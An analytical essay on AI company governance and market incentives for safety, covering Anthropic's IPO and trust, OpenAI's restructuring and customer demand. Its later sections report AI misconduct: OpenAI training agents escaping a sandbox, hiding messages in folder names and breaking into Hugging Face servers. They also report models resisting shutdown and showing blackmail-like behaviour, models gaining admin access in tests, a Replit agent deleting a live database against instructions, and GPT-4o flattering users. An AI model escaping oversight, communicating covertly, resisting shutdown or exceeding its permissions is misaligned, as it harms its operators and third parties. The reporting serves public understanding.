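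This duty still leaves directors a lot of room. Courts rarely overrule directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest, so an ordinary company can hold back a model for two months if its directors believe a scandal would cost more than the delay. The duty is strictest when someone offers to buy the whole company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argues that Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought he was "the wrong guy to police the public square".

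### What a public benefit corporation changes

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of shareholders, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. If Twitter's directors had had that duty, they could have rejected Elon Musk's offer to buy the company.

The change also matters in the earlier example of a delay that costs $5 billion but reduces expected losses by $1.5 billion for the AI company's shareholders and by $18.5 billion for everyone else. Directors of an ordinary company would have to justify the delay by its financial benefit to shareholders, but it costs more than it saves them. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also count the $18.5 billion saved for everyone else.

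But the law does not tell directors how much weight to give the public's losses. The delay is worthwhile if they value a dollar of those losses at 19 cents or more of shareholders' money (3.5 ÷ 18.5), but not if they value it at 10 cents. A court would probably accept either decision, because the statute protects any informed and disinterested choice that a person of sound judgment could have made.

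Only shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against other interests. In a listed company, they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Two percent of Anthropic is about $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, and many investors could meet it. Few would want to sue, since a stricter balance would mostly benefit people who aren't shareholders. No shareholder is known to have won such a case since Delaware introduced public benefit corporations in 2013.

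Public benefit corporation status protects directors who want to be careful but does little to restrain those who don't. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable for doing so. Other companies' experience offers little guidance, because the few publicly traded public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic and their products could not cause a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

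### OpenAI's changes of form

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders to demand a profit, but it also had no shares to sell to investors when its founders decided they needed billions of dollars for compute. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

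A cap on investors' returns can weaken the reward for being first. Suppose an investor put $10 million into a company that can either release a model now or test it first. Releasing now gives her stake a 10 percent chance of being worth $5 billion, while testing first gives it a 50 percent chance of being worth $800 million. Otherwise the stake is worth nothing. Without a cap, she prefers to release now, because the expected value is $500 million rather than $400 million. If her return is capped at 100 times her investment, or $1 billion, the expected value of releasing now falls to $100 million, so she prefers testing. But a cap this high has no effect when the possible payoff is below $1 billion.

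The nonprofit's directors could also dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. They did so on November 17, 2023, when they fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

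The episode shows that investors and staff can defeat a board that has every legal power it needs, because the company is worth little without its researchers and its supply of compute. It does not show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous release, since an independent review attributed the episode to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

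OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had a say because they supervise charities. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation. The change removed the caps on investors' returns, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares in place of its claim on all returns above the caps. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove every director of the business.

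The attorneys general also obtained conditions that go beyond the ordinary law on public benefit corporations. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. A safety committee within the foundation can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, with advice from an internal group.

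Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that these terms are stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, who can attend the business's board meetings but cannot vote.

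Musk, who had donated about $38 million to the nonprofit, challenged the changes in a 2024 lawsuit, arguing that Altman and others had turned a charity into a source of private wealth. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The attorneys general can still enforce the conditions they obtained. Anthropic has no charity above it, so no public official has the same power over its structure.

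### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic relies instead on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees. The trust owns a single share, called Class T, which pays nothing and exists only to elect directors. The prospectus gives the trust a majority of the seven seats on the board, but Ortutay's account shows that its hold on one of them is weaker:

| Seats | Who fills them | Limits |
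|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | None from other shareholders |
| 3 | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders | If most founders cannot agree, their votes follow the public's |
| 1 | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee | The founders are expected to control the committee |

The consent rule applies both to appointing the seventh director and to removing that director without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, the company's employees decide, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting. Employees other than the founders hold a special class of shares for such votes. The trust "kinda" elects a majority of the board, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor.

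Stock exchanges normally require independent directors on a nominating committee. But Nasdaq exempts a company if one holder can elect most of its board, as the trust can at Anthropic. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, explains that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a founder and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The committee limits the trust's power over the board.

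The founders' votes come from one Class F share, which belongs to a company that the seven of them own and is not diluted when more stock is issued. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that the founders could give away 98 percent of their other shares and still control these votes. The share disappears once the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor would need several elections to replace even the directors the trust does not choose.

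The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. In November 2026 there were four: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have, but none of the four is best known for work on it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

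### If the trustees wanted to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks. The trustees think the model is too dangerous to release, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees.

The trustees cannot order him to stop. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus. They can only advise the company and choose directors.

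The trustees might not learn of the problem in time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), an account by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that trustees can request information and must get advance notice of certain major actions. The company may withhold information for some purposes, such as keeping customers' data confidential. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples of actions that require notice: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Selling customers access to a new model may not count as either.

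If the trustees do know, they need the support of four of the seven directors to order Amodei to hold the model back or to dismiss him. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that such decisions must go to the board, so the worried directors might have to raise the matter themselves. If the first three directors the trust chose side with the trustees and the three whom shareholders elected side with Amodei, the seventh director has the deciding vote.

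A vacancy would change the count, as it did in October, when one of the trust's four seats was empty and each side had three directors. loops found that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies and the seat is still empty, Amodei wins the vote. The trustees would want to fill the seat before the vote, which they could do alone unless it is the one that requires the committee's consent.

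The trustees can also replace any of their first three directors who refuse to act. The only holder of a class of shares can usually vote by signing a document, so this could take a few days if the trustees had a candidate ready. Replacing the seventh director without cause would take longer if the committee refused, because thousands of employees would have to vote. Amodei could release the model in the meantime without a vote. With only two weeks, the trustees would probably fail unless the seventh director already agreed with them. They would have a much better chance if they acted several months earlier, while the model was still in training.

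Even a successful vote to dismiss the chief executive might not be final. The founders elect only three directors, so they could not reinstate the chief executive themselves, but they could leave and take much of the staff with them. Anthropic's employees have publicly pushed for more safety and might support the trustees. However, they also own a great deal of stock, which could lead them to side with the chief executive. In 2023, OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman, their dismissed chief executive, who had been about to make many of them rich.

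OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release much faster, because it doesn't have to replace anyone first. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, and the trust chose both its members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Giving this committee the same power would shorten the process from weeks to a day without changing any shareholdings.

### Safe from shareholders, less safe from founders

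Anthropic has protected itself from its shareholders about as well as a listed company can. It warns public investors in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, all in shares that carry no vote on general matters. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, an investor who lost money on a delay would also struggle to sue over it.

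Investors can still use contracts to apply profit pressure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so a long delay could cost Anthropic money it was counting on. This threat has weakened. Zinner estimates that only $10 billion of Google's conditional financing remained after the share offering, less than 9 percent of the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic raised.

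Investors also do not seem to value companies much less when founders keep control. Axios suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because it is a public benefit corporation. But Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the higher returns, since founders of the most promising companies can more easily insist on it. Still, the figures suggest that a company with good prospects can refuse to give investors a vote and still raise money.

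The same votes also protect careless founders. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through special shares, without any trust or duty to balance the public's interests. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would still leave each of them with more than $4 billion at the company's November value. The pledges reduce the money they stand to gain from a risky release, but they may also want to win for reasons other than money.

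Gadinis thinks the trust has limited power to hold Anthropic to its mission. He told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with management have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and "may not be able to remove a majority". He expects the questions investors ask a listed company to be as powerful a check as some parts of the governance structure. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and notes that the founders helped pick the first ones.

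Some forum writers have gone further and suspected that the trust is powerless. They pointed to a provision, which Morley and colleagues described in 2023, that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Outsiders did not know how large that majority had to be, and a few big investors might have reached it. This is less of a worry now that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but the founders' 50.1 percent raises a similar one. If a change required 75 percent and the founders' special share counted towards it, the founders would need only half of the public's votes. In the charter itself, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust, and called for Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

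A trust that can replace three directors whenever it likes has some power. It can put pressure on a chief executive, and it needs to persuade only one more person to dismiss him. It also gains influence when the founders leave and their special share expires. But it cannot reliably stop the founders while they remain united and have the support of their staff.

Anthropic defends the founders' power partly by arguing that they are the right people to hold it, and its prospectus describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also argues that the trustees can weigh profit against the public interest independently because they gain nothing when the share price rises. Morley and colleagues present the shareholders' power to amend the trust as a failsafe against trustees who act badly, and call the arrangement a modest experiment. A trust that nobody could overrule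 would also be dangerous, because five people who answer to no one could make a terrible decision about AI.

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly, and that people who spend their lives in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe that whatever they are doing is good for humanity. A company whose mission is to develop advanced AI responsibly can describe almost any release as serving that mission, because its directors can point to the patients a model might help cure as easily as to the people it might harm.

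### What a charter cannot do about competitors

Suppose the trustees could delay a model's release by eight weeks and cared only about the public, not profit. They might still vote to release it if they expected a rival to release an equally capable model after two weeks, because the last six weeks of the delay would protect hardly anyone.

They might do so even more readily if they shared the founders' view of how to make AI safe. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders believe that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Someone who accepts this has a public-spirited reason to keep up with rivals, and changing who elects the directors does not remove that reason. Open Chinese models may answer dangerous questions that Claude refuses, and Kreps expects competition from them to test whether American companies keep their safeguards.

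In its 2018 charter, a public statement rather than a legal document, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Keeping this promise would remove one competitor at the most dangerous moment, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it has never publicly said that one does. The project it joined would also still have to race against all the companies that had made no such promise.

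## What customers pay for and how that steers AI

A frontier AI company earns the most by building what customers will pay for. Customers could in principle make AI safer by paying more to careful suppliers and leaving careless ones. How much they do this depends on which dangers they can see and which would hurt them.

### Why agents earn more than assistants

Businesses spend much more on wages than on software, so an AI company can charge more for doing a job than for helping someone do it. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that businesses pay an average of less than $75 a month for each person who uses Anthropic's business plan for work other than coding. If an office worker costs $8,000 a month to employ, an agent that did a quarter of that work would be worth up to $2,000 a month to the employer, more than 25 times the average payment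 for the plan.

Anthropic also charges mostly by use, and an agent that works for hours uses far more compute than an assistant that answers a question. By a measure Rijo found in the amended prospectus, existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. Quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year, so most of the growth probably came from existing customers using Claude for more work.

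Falling prices also give AI companies a reason to seek more work for their models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers 40 percent less per task than Opus 5 did. To earn as much as before, Anthropic needs those customers to hand over 67 percent more tasks (1 ÷ 0.6). Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that the company expects that work to come from open-ended assignments that last for weeks and, eventually, from millions of copies of Claude working at once.

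Companies prefer general models to narrow tools because they can sell one model in many occupations. Suppose AI could earn $100 million a year in each of 200 occupations. A company that trains one general model for $5 billion can sell it in all of them and take in $20 billion a year. A company that builds a tool for a single occupation can't spend much more than $100 million a year on it, so the tool may be worse even at that one job. But a general model can also help someone write malware unless its developer prevents it, while a tool that only reads X-rays cannot.

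Buyers also save money by supervising agents less. Suppose a task costs $30 and takes an agent 200 actions. An employee who costs $60 an hour needs a minute to check each action, so the checks cost $200. The employer would save more by dropping the checks than by getting the agent for free, so it will pay extra for an agent that can work alone. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous work, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

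### AI research as a job for AI

AI research is an attractive job to automate because the AI company is its own customer. Franzen reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.15 billion on staff. If automated researchers found a way to do the same work with 40 percent less compute, the company would save about $3.6 billion, more than it spent on staff. It could also use the freed compute to build a better model sooner.

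The skills needed to automate AI research overlap with those customers already pay for. A model that can fix a bank's software can also fix the software that trains models, so a company gets much of the way to automated research by improving its coding product. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* reports that by June 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from the low single digits in early 2025.

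Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company also claims to need it to keep up with its rivals. Yet Anthropic had warned in June that self-improvement without adequate safeguards could make it much harder for people to keep control of AI development (Fortune, 2026).

The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic would lose out only if its rivals automated their research and it did not. No customer asks for recursive self-improvement, and if no company automated its research, none would lose business over it. Customers would wait longer for better models, but a rule that bound every company could delay all the companies equally.

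Anthropic has a reason to present self-improvement to investors as an opportunity, so its claim is not strong evidence. But Mills reports a related admission that is hard to read as a sales pitch. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

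### When users reward flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

That May, OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a new training signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. Many people rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them, so training on ratings makes agreement more common. OpenAI thought that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

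Before the update's release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. The company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. It later called that the wrong decision.

This could happen without anyone at OpenAI choosing profit over safety. The company measured what users liked, trained the model to produce more of it, and got a model that was worse for some of them. Users' complaints made OpenAI act within days, but they complained because the flattery was ridiculous. A milder version might have pleased them for months. Some users will also pay for warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers.

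Flattery is far from catastrophic, but the same kind of training could produce models that seem honest or careful to their raters without being so. A user can see that a plan to sell ice in a blizzard is bad, but someone rating an agent's work on a million lines of code may see only that the agent reports success.

### Why buyers want safe models

The best evidence that markets reward safety is the origin of the chat assistant. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to continue a text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's ratings to train versions that followed instructions. Raters preferred the answers of one of these versions, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, with 175 billion.

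The method came out of alignment research. Paul Christiano, whom OpenAI's foundation appointed in 2026, had helped develop it as a way to make AI pursue goals that people find hard to write down. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which became the first AI model that large numbers of people wanted to use. Work that began as safety research made the product sell, although training on users' ratings later contributed to the flattery in GPT-4o.

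Buyers have even more reason to demand reliability from agents. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of its actions, it has a 13 percent chance of completing 200 actions without one (0.99^200). If it makes a mistake in 0.1 percent of them, the chance is 82 percent. An AI company therefore has to cut errors sharply before it can sell unsupervised work. Franzen adds that the law is unclear about when an agent's actions bind the business that uses it, so buyers need to settle in advance which systems an agent can reach, which decisions a person must approve, and who pays for mistakes.

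When a product harms a buyer, suppliers can react quickly. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, even though the customer had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly, and within days the company began introducing an automatic separation between test databases and live ones.

Whether buyers switch suppliers is less clear. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed businesses that build products on AI models. Only 11 percent had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to customers who disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions concerns about data retention with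 Anthropic's model Fable.

Customers showed little sign of caring about damage to other people. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI's revenue still grew by almost half that quarter. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In one incident, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the quarter when it began disclosing these incidents. Such rapid growth could hide the loss of some worried customers, and the models were being tested rather than doing customers' work. But if buyers had punished either company severely, the effect should be visible in its revenue figures.

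A large buyer may even want fewer restrictions. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Its revenue still more than doubled between the first and second quarters, so a company in high demand could afford to lose that customer.

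### Who pays for a safer chatbot

Most businesses that sell AI products do not train frontier models themselves, so part of the demand for safety comes from these businesses, which operate between the AI company and the public. Tsoy models them with the example of competing travel agencies that all use one provider's chatbot.

Tsoy assumes that agencies lose reputation or face penalties after an accident, but that the provider does not. Both sides can reduce accidents by training the chatbot on more safety data. The provider's data helps every agency, but an agency's own data fits its tasks better.

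Let *x* be the amount of safety data behind an agency's chatbot. Accidents add *b*/*x*^β to the cost of each booking, where *b* measures how expensive accidents are and β how quickly more data reduces them. If each extra dollar of cost per booking lowers the agency's profit by *A* dollars, and a unit of data costs λ, the agency keeps adding data until

β*bA*/*x*^(β+1) = λ, so *x* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

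Competition makes *A* larger. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take bookings from its rivals. It counts those bookings as a gain, although for the agencies as a group they have only moved from one to another. In Tsoy's model, *A* exceeds the value that would maximise the industry's profit by a factor of

(2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ)

where *m* is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their services are. With five agencies, γ at 0.8 and β at 1, the factor is 3.7, and each agency uses 1.9 times as much safety data as would be best for their joint profit. The wish to take customers from rivals, which makes companies hurry in models of a race, makes the agencies more careful here.

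More rivals do not necessarily mean more safety, though. With the same numbers, each agency uses about 20 percent less safety data when there are five agencies than when there are two, because it has fewer bookings over which to spread the cost. Each still uses more than would maximise the agencies' joint profit, because that amount is also lower with five agencies.

The provider, by contrast, benefits only through the fees it negotiates with each agency. Suppose it has the same bargaining power as the agencies, and that an agency's benefit from its data grows with the square root of the amount. If the provider charges a flat subscription, it will use a quarter as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit. If it charges by use, it will use only about an eighth, because a fee on each booking discourages bookings and leaves less to share. Anthropic charges usage fees, so it is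 closer to the second case.

These figures apply when the agencies also train the chatbot. They then make up the shortfall, so customers get an equally safe chatbot, but five agencies each pay for work that the provider could have done once. If the agencies leave all the training to the provider, it may do too little because it receives only part of the benefit, or too much because competition among the agencies raises the fees they will pay for a safer model.

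Tsoy then considers what a government could do, assuming that it can enforce its rules perfectly:

| Intervention | Effect on safety training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for each agency's chatbot | Rises if the minimum is above what agencies would choose | Agencies may stop using the model if the rule is too strict |
| Audits that require a minimum from the provider | The provider does more and the agencies may do less, but the total never falls | The provider may leave the market if the rule is too strict |
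| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits may slow the adoption of AI |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if the money goes to the agencies when they do their own training, and otherwise to the provider | Someone has to fund them |

In an earlier model with one provider and one firm, Laufer and colleagues found that weak regulation could backfire and reduce safety. Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

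### Harm that buyers never see

In the formula for the agencies, *b* includes only the harm that an agency pays for. If β is 1, an agency that pays for one hundredth of the harm uses a tenth of the safety data it would use if it paid for all of it. An agency that pays for none of the harm uses no safety data. Tsoy leaves catastrophes out of the model, but the gap between what buyers lose and what everyone else loses is largest in a catastrophe.

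Sometimes customers want a product that harms someone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made without the consent of the person shown, who suffers psychological and social harm. Better information for customers would not correct this market, because they already get what they want.

Buyers also miss rare failures, even ones that would harm them. Suppose a bank tries an agent on 1,000 tasks before signing a contract. A fault that occurs once in 100 tasks will almost certainly appear, but one that occurs once in a million tasks has only a 0.1 percent chance of appearing, even if it could destroy the records of every bank using the same model at once. The bank therefore can't tell a supplier that has removed the rare fault from one that hasn't, and has no reason to pay the first one more.

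How much customers will pay for safety work depends on the kind of work. They pay readily for reliability, because they suffer from most errors themselves and notice them quickly. An AI company would probably spend heavily on reliability even if it were unregulated and had no concern for humanity.

Filters against misuse are harder to sell than safeguards that protect the customer. Suppose a filter that blocks requests about dangerous pathogens also wrongly blocks one in every 500 requests from a drug company's scientists. None of those scientists was going to build a weapon, so their employer sees only the interruptions and might prefer a supplier with a looser filter. It would pay for a safeguard that stops outsiders from hijacking its AI agents with hidden instructions. An AI company could therefore advertise strong security and still have weak protection against bioterrorism.

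An AI company has some commercial reason to secure its model's weights, but less reason than the public has. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. A thief could also compete with the company, and customers who entrust it with their data want good security in general. But suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion in profit and the public $50 billion in damage. A $500 million security program that lowers the chance of theft by 5 percentage points would save the company $100 million in expected losses and the public $2.5 billion. The company would not spend $500 million to save $100 million. It would buy only enough security to stop ordinary criminals and competitors, which costs less than stopping a foreign intelligence service.

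Research on loss of control shares some of its methods with work on reliability, and every customer wants an agent that follows instructions and stops when told to. The argument that companies will solve most of the problem by making agents that businesses trust holds for faults that show up in ordinary use, but it fails for a model that behaves well whenever someone might be checking, because that model also passes the buyer's trial. Mills notes that Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. If a supplier spent another $200 million to learn whether such behaviour could return in a more capable model, customers would see little except the same product, released some months later.

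## What companies did when safety was costly

If profit and competition make AI companies careless, we would expect them to drop precautions when these become expensive or when a rival pulls ahead. A company that gave up a lot of revenue, or part of its lead, while its rivals carried on would count against the argument. Restraint is weak evidence when the company gives up little, since even a careless company might accept that. A pause straight after an accident is also weak evidence, because even a company that cared only about money might stop while regulators and customers are watching.

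The public cases are a biased sample. A company gains from announcing a pause and loses from announcing a rushed test, so news of rushed tests mostly comes from leaks. In a lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Companies can also hide restraint. Anthropic paused part of its training in the summer of 2026 but didn't reveal this until around the start of September. A company that holds back a dangerous model may never tell its rivals.

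### Less time for tests, less compute for safety

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that the companies were competing for attention but does not show how long the tests would have lasted without that competition.

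The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers sometimes had only days with a new OpenAI model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved blamed competition. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which could explain part of the difference. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, and a week-long test would probably miss capabilities like these.

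In July 2023 OpenAI also pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This case fits the argument well because the chips had an obvious commercial use and the company had named a figure in advance, which outsiders could compare with what it did.

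### Promises with a way out

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

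The clause has a reasonable basis, because a filter protects few people once a rival's model offers the same dangerous help. But if every company adopts such a clause, the least careful one can release all the others from their promises. This resembles Polborn's earlier model, in which each company has a reason to match the loosest restrictions in the industry.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training if safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June of that year, follows the company's Responsible Scaling Policy through its revisions. The first version, from September 2023, stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models outgrew their safeguards, but it also allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024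 the company replaced some numerical thresholds with looser descriptions, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, replaced the commitment to pause with nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and recommendations for the whole industry.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI, an AI governance research group, largely accepted this reasoning and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. It also warned that companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's might now follow its example.

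For the argument about competition, Kaplan's statement is better evidence than the timing of the change. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that each revision came at a higher valuation, from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. But Anthropic's value rose so steadily that a revision at almost any date would have fitted this pattern. Kaplan, by contrast, named rivals as the reason. (A company would rather blame its rivals than its investors, so even this is not proof.)

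It is less clear what the public lost through the change, because Anthropic gave up an obligation it had not yet needed to meet. The essay mentions a prediction market that put the chance of the company ever pausing under its policy at 2 percent, down from about a third. Within months Anthropic had paused some training and delayed a new model anyway. It was still somewhat willing to stop, but outsiders could no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

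### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was part of the job, but that the company objected to the manner of communicating with it. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

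Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate rule about secrets and still frighten its staff by enforcing it. To judge the two accounts, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI punishes favorable leaks as severely. No public evidence connects the decision to revenue or a release date. But if OpenAI's remaining researchers now tell METR less, rivals will find it harder to learn whether the company is keeping any promise it makes about speed.

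### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good case for studying whether haste causes accidents, because OpenAI and outside investigators have both published detailed accounts. OpenAI's report traces the attack to May 8, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files, which was impossible because it had no internet access. It tried to get online through Artifactory, a store of software packages and one of the few tools it could reach. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it needed. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, using the store as a message board.

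OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a run of ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software through a particular flaw. The staff on call traced the activity to the message board and advised that the run could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the store, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator powers over it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and restarted the tests on July 7. The managers responsible for incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

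A day later, agents built a new communication channel by hiding messages in folder names. They got onto the internet through another flaw and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

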